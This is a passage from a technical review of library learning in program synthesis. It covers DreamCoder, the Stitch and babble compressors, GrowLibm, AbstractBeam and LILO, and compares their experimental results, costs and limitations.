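In text editing, a typical problem is to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and do the same for other names. Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated problems and tested it on 108 from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% after. The competition's best system, CVC4, had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under the same limits. The competition supplied a hand-made set of primitives for each problem,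 whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. The improvement over 3.7% can't be credited to the library alone, because training also improved the network.

### The full system and its reduced versions

The main evaluation covered six domains. Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, later reran DreamCoder on all six with these problem sets:

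| Domain | What the program has to do | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lists | Turn one list into another | 109 | 78 |
| Text editing | Reformat a piece of text | 128 | 108 |
| LOGO | Draw a given picture | 80 | 80 |
| Towers | Build a given tower | 54 | 53 |
| Text patterns | Describe what five strings have in common | 128 | 128 |
| Formulas | Fit a curve to data points | 100 | 100 |

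DreamCoder never trained on the test problems. To make the list test harder, Ellis and colleagues removed 31 problems that plain enumeration could solve within ten minutes.

The DreamCoder paper compares the full system with one version without library learning and another without the network. Two further versions, one with a network and one without, added every solution to the library whole. Memorised solutions can be useful building blocks, but they are less flexible than functions with parameters. A program that finds the third largest element, for example, can't find the fifth largest unless the position becomes a parameter.

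In every domain, the full system did at least as well as the best alternative. The largest gaps were in LOGO and tower building, where the full system solved nearly 100% of the test problems and no reduced version solved more than 60%. The full DreamCoder system took a mean of 54 seconds and a median of 15 seconds to solve a problem.

One text-pattern example shows what library learning and the network can each add. Given five American phone numbers such as (715) 967-2697, the full system found the pattern `(ddd) ddd-dddd`, where `d` is any digit. Without library learning, it found `.ddd) ddd.dddd`, where a dot stands for any character. This pattern has the right number of digits but also allows "m627) 674,0602". Without the network, DreamCoder found a much looser pattern that allows "z40192) 51(8".

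These results show that DreamCoder needs both parts to do well in LOGO and tower building, but not how much each part contributes, since removing one also weakens the other. The memorising version with a network is a more specific control because it also keeps a growing library. Its lower scores suggest that extracting shared functions is better than storing finished programs.

Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with its predecessor, EC², to show the value of refactoring. DreamCoder's advantage was largest on lists and modest in LOGO and tower building. But the two systems also train their networks differently, so refactoring may not explain the whole difference. The researchers ran DreamCoder five times, but ran EC² three times in most domains, twice in LOGO and not at all on text patterns.

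### Do deeper libraries solve more problems?

Ellis and colleagues also measured each library's depth, or how many layers it had. Greater depth correlated with solving more problems (r = 0.79). Library size correlated less strongly.

Each data point is one cycle of one run in one domain. As a run goes on, its library gets deeper, its network trains on better data, and it solves more problems. Depth and success would therefore rise together even if depth had no effect. Solving more problems can also deepen the library, because every new solution gives the compressor more code in which to find another layer. The data points also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, since a library shares most of its functions with the library from the cycle before. At any given depth, runs with a network solved more problems than runs without one, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

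Depth also has no direct effect on the search. Suppose we rewrite every definition in a finished library using only primitives, so that no learned function calls another. The function for the nth largest element still takes one call, and the search tries the same programs in the same order. If layers help, they must do so while the library is being learned, by leading the system to functions it would not otherwise have found. One could test this by forbidding learned functions from calling each other during training and comparing the results.

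### Experiments that change only the library

Later experiments are better evidence that a library helps. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, ran plain enumeration with the original primitives and again with the best library DreamCoder had learned. Grand and colleagues did a similar test with a fixed time limit. Their version of DreamCoder used a faster compressor and received a description of each task in English during training, but not during this test. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

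| Study and domain | Primitives only | With DreamCoder's library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wong and colleagues, drawing | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, questions about scenes | 27.8% | 53.6% |
| Grand and colleagues, drawing | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Grand and colleagues, questions about scenes | 29.1% | 91.6% |
| Grand and colleagues, string editing | 22.0% | 41.6% |

No network guided the search in either column, so guidance can't explain these gains. Some of the improvement could come from the weights that accompany a learned library, which make frequently used primitives more probable. But the gains are large, especially in drawing, where enumeration with primitives solved almost nothing.

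A learned library helps less if the starting language already contains advanced functions. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder to ARC puzzles, the network almost doubled the number of solved tasks, while the learned library added only a few. They suggest that the many operations they supplied at the start left less for the compressor to find.

DreamCoder's performance also depends on which functions its library contains. Palmarini and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing new functions. Their version added the functions that the network predicted were most likely to be needed, including for unsolved problems, rather than those that best compressed existing solutions. When the gap between the two systems was widest, the new version's performance on test problems was 13.25% higher for lists and more than 17% higher for towers, formulas and drawings, although both had solved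 similar numbers of training problems by then. The gap narrowed towards the end of training, and there was hardly any difference in text editing.

Palmarini and colleagues also measured reuse, counting how many test problems each system eventually solved with functions it had added early in training. In every domain where they measured this, the early functions chosen by the network appeared in more solutions than those chosen by compression. When there are few solutions to learn from, compression seems to be worse than the network at selecting functions that later problems will need.

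### Learning physics formulas from list operations

In two further experiments, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder very basic starting languages. The first covered 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American physics exams. For each law, DreamCoder received numerical examples and had to find the formula. It started with arithmetic and a few list operations such as `map` and `fold`, but no functions for vectors.

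DreamCoder first learned vector operations, including addition, length and the inner product. It then used them to build more specialised functions, such as a general form for inverse-square laws, in which a quantity falls with the square of the distance. It used this form to express both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The data were in Planck units, which set the constants in both laws to 1, so the two formulas have the same structure.

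After eight cycles, DreamCoder had solved 93.3% of the problems in its best run and 84.3% on average, compared with 86.6% and 81.1% for EC². The best runs differ by four problems, but DreamCoder had more chances of a good run, with five runs to EC²'s three. The averages differ by about two problems. Ellis and colleagues call this a slight edge and attribute it to the network's ability to avoid equivalent formulas.

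This experiment had no held-out problems, so the scores measure how many of the given laws each system could fit. Finding a formula for data about one known law is also much easier than discovering the law, because a person has already decided which quantities to measure and which numbers belong together.

### Rediscovering fold and unfold

The second experiment used 20 basic programming tasks of the kind found in introductory courses. The starting language was a small subset of the 1959 version of Lisp, plus a general mechanism for recursion. It had no built-in `map`, `fold` or list-length function.

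DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks in about five days on 64 processors. It first learned `fold` and then its counterpart `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It used these two to define all its other recursive functions, including `map`, `filter` and one that computes a list's length. Programmers had already studied this style, which is called "origami programming" because it consists of folding and unfolding.

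EC² learned 14 functions from the same tasks, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general. It failed on the harder tasks that combine two lists element by element, such as subtracting [0 5 1] from [1 8 2] to get [1 3 1].

Ellis and colleagues ran DreamCoder without its network in this experiment because 20 tasks were too few to train it usefully. The result is therefore strong evidence that refactoring can build a layered library and that the layers make further problems solvable. But the experiment was small and used textbook exercises, many of which are known to have neat solutions with `fold` and `unfold`. As in the physics experiment, there were no held-out problems.

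### Longer programs, messier problems and computing cost

DreamCoder's LOGO score was near-perfect, but it did much worse on a harder set of drawings designed by Wong and colleagues, whose solutions are much longer when written in primitives. It solved 49.6% of the test problems in its best run and 42.6% on average. Results varied a lot between runs that differed only in the random order of the problems. An unlucky order can have lasting effects because early solutions determine which functions the system learns, and Wong and colleagues note that poor functions make later searches harder.

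The problems are also much cleaner than those in ordinary programming. List problems come with correct examples, and each drawing problem shows the exact picture to reproduce. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that "much real-world data is far messier". In most domains, the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so good results show that a library transfers to similar problems. Text editing is a stronger test because its competition problems came from elsewhere.

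Training usually took about a day per domain on 20 to 100 processors. Grand and colleagues say that a single domain takes more than two months of processor time, much of which goes into finding basic functions that human programmers already know. The experiment with early Lisp took about a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI. They suggest starting from richer foundations, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages.

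The DreamCoder paper also calls the full problem of constructing a programming language "a major open challenge". DreamCoder learns functions, but not "data types, idioms, and design patterns". It can only combine the types it has, whereas a programmer writing a calendar application may begin by deciding how to represent a date, which affects every function that follows.

Three years after DreamCoder's publication, a language model without a learned library did better on the harder LOGO drawings. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, started from the 200 training problems and, unlike DreamCoder, their solutions. They had a language model write many similar programs, ran them to get pictures, and trained a second model to predict the program from the picture. The second model solved 90% of the test problems.

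The model needed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor. It did worse on hand-drawn pictures and when Li and Ellis trained it on short programs and tested it on long ones. But when the test problems resembled the training data, a program's length poorly predicted how many attempts the model needed. This weakens the first premise of the case for libraries, that the computation needed to find a program rises steeply with its length, at least for a well-trained language model and programs of this size.

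## Stitch and babble: finding shared code faster

DreamCoder's compressor can handle the short programs that its own search finds, but it can't handle much longer ones. Bowers and colleagues gave it 250 drawing programs averaging 76 symbols each. After several hours with 256 GB of memory, it had not found any shared functions.

DreamCoder computes rewritings of every program before checking which of them match anything. In their paper on *babble*, Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022) point out that DreamCoder also wastes work when it makes candidate functions. It takes a piece of a program and turns any selection of its parts into parameters. A piece with ten separate parts allows 2¹⁰ (1,024) selections, and many of the resulting functions are not useful anywhere else.

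Two compressors presented at the same conference in January 2023 avoid much of this work. Stitch, by Bowers and colleagues, compares programs as written. The other, babble, also matches code that looks different but means the same.

### How Stitch builds a function

Stitch starts with a function that consists of a single hole, written ??. A hole stands for code that Stitch has not chosen yet, so it matches every piece of every program. At each step, Stitch fills one hole with either a parameter or a primitive, which may bring new holes for its arguments. The function is complete when no holes remain.

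Filling a hole makes a function more specific, so it can lose matches but never gain any. For example, (+ 3 ??) matches every sum that begins with 3, while (+ 3 (* ?? ??)) matches only those that add a product to 3. This lets Stitch calculate an upper limit on what any completion of an unfinished function could save. It adds up the sizes of all the pieces of code that the unfinished function matches, since a function can't save more than the code it replaces. If Stitch already has a complete function that saves more than this limit, it discards the unfinished one and all its completions.

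Suppose a system has written these five programs, which have 33 symbols in total, not counting brackets:

```text
(+ 3 (* 2 (- 5 1)))
(+ 3 (* 2 (- 8 1)))
(+ 3 (* 2 (- 6 1)))
(/ (+ 3 (* 2 (- 9 1))) 4)
(+ 4 7)
```

The table shows some of the unfinished functions that Stitch would consider:

| Unfinished function | Places it matches | Most it could save |
|---|---:|---:|
| (+ ?? ??) | 5 | 31 |
| (* ?? ??) | 4 | 20 |
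| (- ?? ??) | 4 | 12 |
| (/ ?? ??) | 1 | 9 |
| (+ 3 ??) | 4 | 28 |
| (+ 4 ??) | 1 | 3 |
| (+ 3 (* 2 (- ?? 1))) | 4 | 28 |

Stitch explores the functions with the highest limits first, which leads it from (+ ?? ??) towards (+ 3 (* 2 (- ?? 1))). Filling the last hole with a parameter completes the function f(x) = (+ 3 (* 2 (- x 1))). Each of its four calls, such as (f 5), replaces seven symbols with two. Together they save 20 symbols, or 13 after subtracting the seven in the definition.

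Stitch can now discard every unfinished function that could save at most 12 symbols, including (- ?? ??) and (/ ?? ??), without looking at any of their completions. It still has to explore (* ?? ??), whose limit is 20, although the best completion, (* 2 (- x 1)), saves only seven. The limit is too high because it leaves out the symbols needed to define and call the function. But it never underestimates a saving, so Stitch can't discard the best function.

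Another rule removes pointless parameters. In (+ x (* ?? ??)), the parameter x would be 3 at all four matches, so Stitch drops this version in favour of one with 3 written into the function. When Bowers and colleagues switched this rule off, Stitch ran out of memory on five of eight large sets of programs. Without the upper limits, Stitch examined 12 to 208 times as many unfinished functions.

After finding the best function, Stitch rewrites all the programs with it and starts again. Later functions can therefore call earlier ones, which makes the library hierarchical. However, choosing the best function in each round doesn't guarantee the best library, because another set of functions may be more useful together than the ones chosen one at a time.

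### Stitch compared with DreamCoder

Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder's compressor on the programs DreamCoder had written in its original experiments on lists, text, LOGO, towers and physics. Both compressors learned the same number of functions from each set of programs. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per function on a single processor core. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compressor, which had eight cores, and used less than a hundredth of the memory.

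Stitch compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder in every test on text, LOGO, towers and physics, and often much better. On lists it usually did better, but it sometimes did worse because it can't learn some functions that take other functions as input. The comparison somewhat favours Stitch because it uses Stitch's method of counting every primitive equally, while DreamCoder gives each primitive a weight that suits its own search. The comparison measured only compression, so it doesn't show whether a system would solve more problems with Stitch's libraries.

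Bowers and colleagues also tested Stitch on eight sets of 250 programs for drawing objects or building towers, with average lengths from 76 to 189 symbols. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of the programs in each set. Rewritten with these functions, the other 20% shrank by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6, almost as much as the programs Stitch had learned from. Stitch took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds per set.

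These functions clearly apply to new programs. But the collection was designed to have layers of shared structure, and the new programs were a random sample from the same sets. Ordinary software may have less shared structure, and a new project may resemble the previous one less closely.

Rewriting is still useful for functions that take other functions as input. Bowers and colleagues combined a version of Stitch with a single step of DreamCoder's rewriting and ran it on programs from the early-Lisp experiment. The combination found `fold`, `unfold`, `map`, `filter` and a function that combines two lists element by element in under an hour. DreamCoder needed four steps of rewriting, which took about two and a half days, to find all five.

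### Equal programs that look different

Like DreamCoder, Stitch can't swap the numbers in a sum, so it doesn't recognise that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 can both be written as x + 1.

Cao and colleagues give an example in which tidier code leads to a worse library. Three drawing programs contain polygons of various sizes and have 208 symbols in total. A function that draws a polygon with any number of sides at any size reduces the total to 72, including the function itself. But two of the hexagons in the original programs contain a useless instruction to scale them by 1. Deleting these instructions shrinks the programs to 196 symbols, but those hexagons no longer match the polygons that are scaled. A symbol-by-symbol compressor then learns a function for unscaled polygons only, so the programs have to repeat the scaling instruction and the total comes to 81 symbols.

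To avoid this, babble takes a list of equations along with the programs. This example needs only one equation, F = scale(F, 1) for any figure F. With it, babble can put the useless instruction back wherever that reveals shared code.

This equation can be applied endlessly, since a figure scaled by 1 can be scaled by 1 again. An equality graph, the E-graph mentioned earlier, represents all the resulting expressions in a finite space. It groups equal expressions into classes, and each operation takes classes as its arguments instead of individual expressions. The class for a hexagon contains the original drawing instructions and a scale operation whose argument is the same class. Following this loop any number of times gives a hexagon scaled by 1 that many times.

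The other part of the method is anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that two expressions share. It compares them from the outside in, keeps whatever is the same, and replaces each difference with a parameter. Here are a hexagon and an octagon, slightly simplified, followed by their common pattern:

```text
scale(rotate(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)
scale(rotate(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)

scale(rotate(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)
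```

The first expression has a 6 wherever the second has an 8, so all three places get the same parameter, X. The sizes 1 and 2 become a second parameter, Y. This produces one candidate function without trying every combination of parts that could become parameters.

To find candidate functions, babble applies anti-unification to pairs of classes in the equality graph, reusing the results for small parts when it processes larger ones. Each candidate matches at least two pieces of code and is no more general than those two pieces require. From these candidates, babble looks for the set that gives the smallest total size.

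### What the equations add and what they cost

On DreamCoder's own programs, babble achieved better compression and was 10 to 100 times faster, using one processor core to DreamCoder's eight. Cao and colleagues also ran it on four of the large sets of drawings on which Bowers and colleagues had tested Stitch. The table gives the total number of symbols, including the library:

| Drawings | Original | Compressed without equations | Compressed with equations |
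|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Vehicles | 35,427 | 6,477 | 5,505 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 6,798 | 5,037 |
| Furniture | 42,936 | 10,539 | 9,417 |
| Nuts and bolts, tidied | 18,259 | 2,215 | 1,744 |

Most of the compression comes from finding shared code, and the equations shrink the result by a further 11% to 26%. The last row repeats the polygon example on a larger scale. Removing useless instructions made the result worse when the equations weren't used, but made no difference when they were.

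People who know the domain have to write these equations. Each set of drawings needed between 7 and 17 equations, and Cao and colleagues wrote them for only two of DreamCoder's five domains, the ones they understood best. This is a modest amount of work for a small drawing language, but a general-purpose language has far more operations, and many of them have side effects that make it harder to state when two programs are equal.

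The method may also miss the best library. Unlike Stitch, babble can choose several functions together, but there are too many combinations to check, so it keeps only the most promising ones. It also derives each candidate function from a pair of expressions, so it can miss one that covers more. From f(a + a), f(a + c) and f(c + c), the three pairs yield f(a + X), f(X + X) and f(X + c). Each covers only two of the expressions, and babble never considers f(X + Y), which covers all three. Cao and colleagues argue that such cases become rare when a pattern occurs many times.

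*Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) adapts babble's algorithm for use outside programming, to look for recurring patterns in the harmony of jazz pieces. A piece can have several valid analyses, and the equality graph stores them together, just as babble stores equivalent programs.

### GrowLibm: choosing functions for numerical software

In *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026) apply library learning to scientific software in everyday use. Their system, GrowLibm, suggests mathematical functions worth an expert's time to implement well. They tested it on parts of PROJ (which converts map coordinates), CoolProp (which calculates properties of fluids) and Basilisk (which simulates spacecraft).

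One of its suggestions for PROJ is log((1 + x)/(1 − x)). This formula or a close variant appears in at least eight places in PROJ's code, sometimes with the plus and minus signs swapped. Computing it directly is inaccurate when x is close to zero because of rounding. An expert can write a faster and more accurate version, but first has to know that this formula matters more than the hundreds of others in the software.

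GrowLibm doesn't choose functions by compression. It uses Herbie, an existing tool that searches for faster or more accurate ways to calculate a formula, and collects the expressions that Herbie considers along the way. An equality graph removes duplicates such as log(1 + x) and log(x + 1). GrowLibm then ranks the remaining candidates by a score:

score = frequency × urgency ÷ size

Frequency is how often the expression came up in Herbie's search, and urgency is how inaccurate Herbie's best version of it still is. A common formula that Herbie can already calculate accurately gets a low score, even though a compressor might select it.

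GrowLibm suggested 12 functions. A student who had never implemented mathematical functions wrote them with the help of GPT-5.3 Codex and short instructions from an expert. Herbie then used ten of them in its improved versions of the code, including the only one suggested for CoolProp, which appeared 87 times. It never used the other two, sin(x/y) and cos(x/y), because their accurate versions were roughly a million times slower than the straightforward ones.

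By Herbie's estimates, the new functions made code up to 2.2 times faster at the same accuracy. In one part of PROJ, the best accuracy Herbie could reach rose from 56.0% to 93.5%. The effect on complete programs was smaller and more mixed. Regehr and colleagues built a prototype that inserts three of the functions while PROJ compiles, and it made 26 replacements across five map projections. Two projections became faster, by 5.1% and 0.1%; two became slower, by 3.9% and 6.5%; and one had no matching code.

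This shows that software written by people contains shared formulas that an automatic method can find in a few hours. But GrowLibm counted uses in the same code it had taken the functions from, so the counts are not evidence of reuse in new code. These functions help because someone has implemented them well, whereas DreamCoder's functions help by making programs shorter and easier to find. Unlike DreamCoder's, they also don't build on one another, since each of the 12 is a short formula made of standard operations.

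### AbstractBeam: problems that were not designed to repeat

DreamCoder's list problems include groups that differ only in one number, such as adding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. In *AbstractBeam*, Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) object that this makes shared functions unusually easy to find. They tested library learning on list problems that other researchers had written for LambdaBeam, a system without a learned library.

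LambdaBeam starts with small pieces of code, runs them, and uses a neural network to decide which results to combine next. AbstractBeam adds Stitch, which extracts functions from the solved problems. Zenkner and colleagues divided 100 handwritten problems into two halves, learned functions from one half and tested on the other, and then swapped them. They also tested both libraries on 100 problems generated by a computer, which had a different mix of solutions:

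| Test problems | LambdaBeam | AbstractBeam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten, first split | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Handwritten, second split | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Generated, first split | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| Generated, second split | 51.2% | 52.4% |

The gains on handwritten problems are statistically significant but small, at 3.5% of 50 problems, or fewer than two. They seem to come from the library, because AbstractBeam did better mainly at program lengths where its solutions used learned functions, and no better where they rarely did. Both systems had the same time limit per problem, but AbstractBeam needed extra computation during training to generate new examples as its library grew.

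On the generated problems, the library made no significant difference to the number solved, and it slowed the search down. For problems that both systems solved, the average time rose from 1.37 seconds to 3.62, whereas on handwritten problems it fell from 4.57 seconds to 2.57. This is the utility problem from planning research again. AbstractBeam did use its learned functions on the generated problems, but they didn't shorten the search enough to make up for the extra options.

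### Choosing functions for problems still to come

In the Stitch experiments, later programs resembled earlier ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* examines whether people choose better functions than a compressor does when problems change over time.

In its two experiments, 60 people rebuilt black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They had six simple shapes, such as a line and a triangle, and seven operations, such as reflecting a pattern or adding one to another. They could save any intermediate pattern as a helper and reuse it in any later task.

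In the first experiment, each of the 14 patterns built on an earlier one, so finished patterns made good helpers. In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. The researchers made each group by combining the same hidden part with another shape in four different ways. After the first pattern in a group, this part was the most useful thing to save. But when the part has appeared only once, a compressor has little basis for choosing it over the whole pattern, which is larger and would give more compression if it came up again.

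The study compared people with six models. One had no library and ran out of computing budget on the seventh pattern of the first experiment and the ninth of the second. Another saved only its finished patterns. It completed the first experiment but failed from the ninth pattern of the second onward. A model that saved helpers at random failed on the last four patterns of the first experiment. Three models finished both experiments: a DreamCoder-style compressor and two versions of GPT-5.2, one of which could see the earlier tasks.

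People completed 92.4% of the patterns in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. They took about four steps per pattern on average, while the programs written without helpers had about nine. The number of steps people took stayed roughly constant even as the patterns became more complex.

To compare the helpers themselves, the researchers calculated how much each set would compress the solutions to the whole series, including patterns that had not appeared yet. In the first experiment, people's helpers and the ordinary compressor's both did almost as well as those of a compressor that knew the whole series in advance. In the second, people's helpers still came close, but the ordinary compressor's did worse. People's helpers scored higher than GPT-5.2's in both experiments.

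This is good evidence that compressing past solutions can select the wrong functions when problems follow a changing pattern, but weaker evidence about how people choose functions. The researchers didn't build a model that predicts future tasks, so they couldn't test whether such a model would behave like a person. They also scored the helper functions that participants created most often, which filters out individual mistakes and may make the typical participant look better than they were. GPT-5.2 ran at its low reasoning setting, and newer models may choose better helpers.

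Palmarini and colleagues' results with DreamCoder also suggest that compression is not always the best way to choose functions. Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, propose a more direct test of a language. They divide the examples for each problem into two sets. In a good language, the shortest programs that fit the first set also give the right answers on the second.

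This test, unlike compression, penalises a language that makes wrong programs too short. Suppose the only example for a problem turns 2 into 4, and the intended program squares its input. If the library has a function for doubling but none for squaring, the shortest program that fits the example may be one that doubles its input. A compressor can't account for this, because it is given only correct solutions and rewards functions that shorten them. Krogmeier and Madhusudan prove that, for a certain class of languages, an algorithm can always find a language that passes their test or establish that none exists, but they describe the problem as "algorithmically very complex".

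## LILO: a language model writes programs and a compressor builds the library

The systems described so far learn from programs and from examples of what programs should do. People can often describe a problem in words as well, which can show how the problem divides into parts. For example, "a small nine-sided polygon next to a small square" names the two shapes in a drawing. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* presents LAPS, a 2021 extension of DreamCoder that learns from such descriptions. In 2023, LILO added a large language model that reads the descriptions and writes programs.

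### What words add to DreamCoder

LAPS learns which words go with which functions. It gives a program ρ and its description d a joint probability under the library L:

P[ρ, d|L] = P[ρ|L] × P[d|ρ, L]

The first factor is DreamCoder's usual preference for short programs made of common functions. The second, taken from a translation model of the early 1990s, multiplies separate probabilities for pairs of words and functions. In the drawing problems, a hexagon is a "six gon". If many solved problems with the word "gon" use a polygon function, that pair becomes probable, and the search tries the polygon function early whenever "gon" appears.

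LAPS also uses the translation model to improve the training data, by writing descriptions for the fantasies that help to train DreamCoder's network. In Wong and colleagues' tests, a network that learned only from solved problems and their real descriptions solved 23.2% of drawings on average, compared with 42.6% for DreamCoder without descriptions.

LAPS also uses words to choose library functions, by adding a term to the description length that favours functions with a clear counterpart among them. For example, if most of the polygons solved so far have sides of length 3, a compressor may build that length into its polygon function, because a second parameter would make every call longer. But the word "gon" applies to polygons of every size, so it better matches the more general function, which takes the length as a parameter.

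Wong and colleagues added these uses of language one at a time, with the same search time per problem. They also tried a rule that an unfamiliar word probably refers to a function the system has rarely used. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with averages for drawing and scenes:

| System | String editing | Drawing | Questions about scenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamCoder, no descriptions | 33.4% | 42.6% | 73.9% |
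| Descriptions guide the search | 52.2% | 52.9% | 88.1% |
| Rule for unfamiliar words added | 57.0% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Descriptions also guide the choice of functions | 54.6% | 82.0% | 95.9% |

Most of the improvement in string editing and drawing came from better search. Using words to choose functions made a clear difference only for scenes.

LAPS nevertheless learned better libraries than DreamCoder in all three domains. Plain enumeration without descriptions solved 62.2% of the drawings and 93.0% of the scene questions with LAPS's best library, compared with 41.4% and 53.6% with DreamCoder's. Some of this advantage may be indirect, since a better search gives the compressor more solutions to work with.

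These descriptions came from templates, which use words very consistently. LAPS scored 58.6% on drawings when Wong and colleagues trained and tested it on descriptions written by people, compared with 98.2% in its best run with templates.

### LILO's cycle

LILO starts with a set of primitives and a few simple solved problems. Each cycle covers 96 training problems and has four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's Codex, writes up to 16 programs for each problem. Its prompt lists the library functions, some solved problems with their descriptions, and the description of the new problem. LILO runs each program to check whether it solves the problem.
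2. A DreamCoder-style search, guided by a recognition model, looks for further solutions. It has between 10 and 30 minutes per problem, depending on the domain.
3. Stitch extracts up to ten functions from all the solutions and rewrites the solutions to use them.
4. A second language model, GPT-3.5, gives each function a name and a description. Grand and colleagues call this step AutoDoc.

The two searches use different inputs. Codex receives only the description, so it has to write the program for a drawing problem without access to the picture, which the recognition model does receive.

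Stitch is fast enough that LILO can discard its learned functions in every cycle and build a new library from the primitives, so a poor function from an early cycle doesn't have to stay.

### A function before and after naming

With parameter names added for readability, one of the functions Stitch found in the string-editing programs was:

```text
fn_51(first, second, word) =
  fn_46(word, fn_44(word, second, first), not fn_42)
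```

After AutoDoc had named it and the functions it calls, it became:

```text
replace_consonant_with_substring(first, second, word) =
  replace_if_match_substring(word,
    replace_first_occurrence(word, second, first),
    not vowel_regex)
```

Here `word` is the word to edit, and `first` and `second` are the pieces of text to insert. `replace_first_occurrence` takes these two pieces in reverse order. If the word begins with a consonant, the function replaces that letter with the two pieces. For example, with "g" and "d", "table" becomes "gdable", while "apple" stays the same.

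The function also shows how LILO builds layers. Stitch extracted `vowel_regex`, which matches any of the five vowels, from programs in which Codex had listed them. Codex had learned from its training text which letters are vowels, whereas an enumerative search would have to find them among 26⁵, or about 12 million, possible five-letter sequences.

AutoDoc writes each name from the function's code and up to ten examples of its use, and some names are wrong. `replace_first_occurrence` replaces the first letter of a word with two pieces of text, without searching for an occurrence of anything. In the scene library, `filter_objects_by_material` takes no material as input and always selects metal objects. Grand and colleagues found a drawing function described as doubling the line's length at every step, although the length stays constant.

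### Solve rates and costs

Grand and colleagues ran each system three times and tested it on 500 string-editing problems, 103 questions about scenes and 111 LOGO drawings. Their version of DreamCoder also received descriptions and used Stitch. The table gives the average percentage solved:

| System | String editing | Scenes | LOGO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamCoder | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
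| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| LILO without search or names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| LILO without search | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 48.9% |

The language model had the largest effect in string editing, where, without a library, it solved 32 percentage points more of the problems than DreamCoder. It improved from cycle to cycle because its prompt could draw on a growing collection of solved problems. Grand and colleagues describe this as library learning without compression.

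They also estimated what each system's search cost per training cycle. Codex was free for researchers at the time, so they used the price of GPT-3.5 instead:

| System | String editing | Scenes | LOGO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamCoder | $1.16 | $0.71 | $2.07 |
| Language model alone | $1.65 | $1.66 | $2.19 |
| Language model and search, no library | $2.84 | $2.57 | $4.24 |
| LILO | $2.93 | $2.58 | $4.08 |

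*TurtleBench* (2024), a later benchmark of drawing problems, lists a higher average on these LOGO drawings for LAPS (82%) than for LILO (49%), although LAPS has no large language model. But the LAPS and LILO results are hard to compare, because Grand and colleagues' own DreamCoder runs averaged 28.5%, well below the 42.6% that Wong and colleagues had reported with the same search time. Grand and colleagues suggest that LAPS's word-by-word translation suits this domain particularly well.

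### How much the library adds

The fairest test of LILO's library is a comparison with a version that has the same language model and the same kind of search but no library. That version's estimated search costs are within 4% of LILO's, so the two are nearly matched in compute. The library raised the share of tasks solved by 0.5 percentage points in string editing, 0.3 in scenes and 11.1 in LOGO. Scenes left little room for improvement because the version without a library already solved 96.4% of the tasks.

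The LOGO average depends heavily on one run. The published averages, best results and standard deviations are enough to work out how many of the 111 drawings each run solved. Grand and colleagues also repeated the experiment with descriptions written by people:

| Descriptions | Language model and search, no library | LILO |
|---|---:|---:|
| From templates | 50, 41 and 35 | 82, 46 and 35 |
| Written by people | 23, 18 and 15 | 44, 32 and 24 |

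With template descriptions, LILO's middle run solved only five more drawings than the middle run without a library, and the weakest run of each solved 35. The second row is stronger evidence, because every LILO run there solved more drawings than any run without a library. Three runs are very few, but the library seems to help with LOGO. In the other two domains, the differences remained small when people wrote the descriptions.

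Without the enumerative search, the language model did no better with a library than without one in any domain, even when the library's functions had names. In string editing, the library lowered the share of tasks solved from 76% to 53%, and names raised it only to 63%. Names recovered most of the loss for scenes. On LOGO drawings, the model solved 32.1% without a library and 21.0% with one, whether or not the functions had names.

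LILO's gain on LOGO therefore probably came through the enumerative search, which function names don't affect. Grand and colleagues report that this search helped most with drawings such as snowflakes and staircases, whose structure is hard to infer from a description. They didn't test a version that combined search with unnamed functions, so we don't know how much naming contributes to the complete system.

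### The library without the language model

The timed enumeration that Grand and colleagues ran with DreamCoder's finished library, without a language model or descriptions, also covered the other systems. For the two systems that had not built a library, they ran Stitch on the finished solutions:

| Source of the library | String editing | Scenes | LOGO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamCoder | 41.6% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
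| Language model's solutions | 43.0% | 89.6% | 27.3% |
| Solutions from language model and search | 55.7% | 89.0% | 27.6% |
| LILO | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

All four libraries did much better than the primitives alone, which solved less than 30% of the problems in every domain. LILO's library is therefore still very useful without the language model, and its functions transfer to problems that were not used to choose them.

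The second row helps explain the earlier results. The language model's solutions contained enough shared code to raise the LOGO score from 0.9% to 27.3%, yet the model did worse on LOGO when it had a library. The same kind of library can greatly help a search that starts from primitives without helping a model that can already write long programs.

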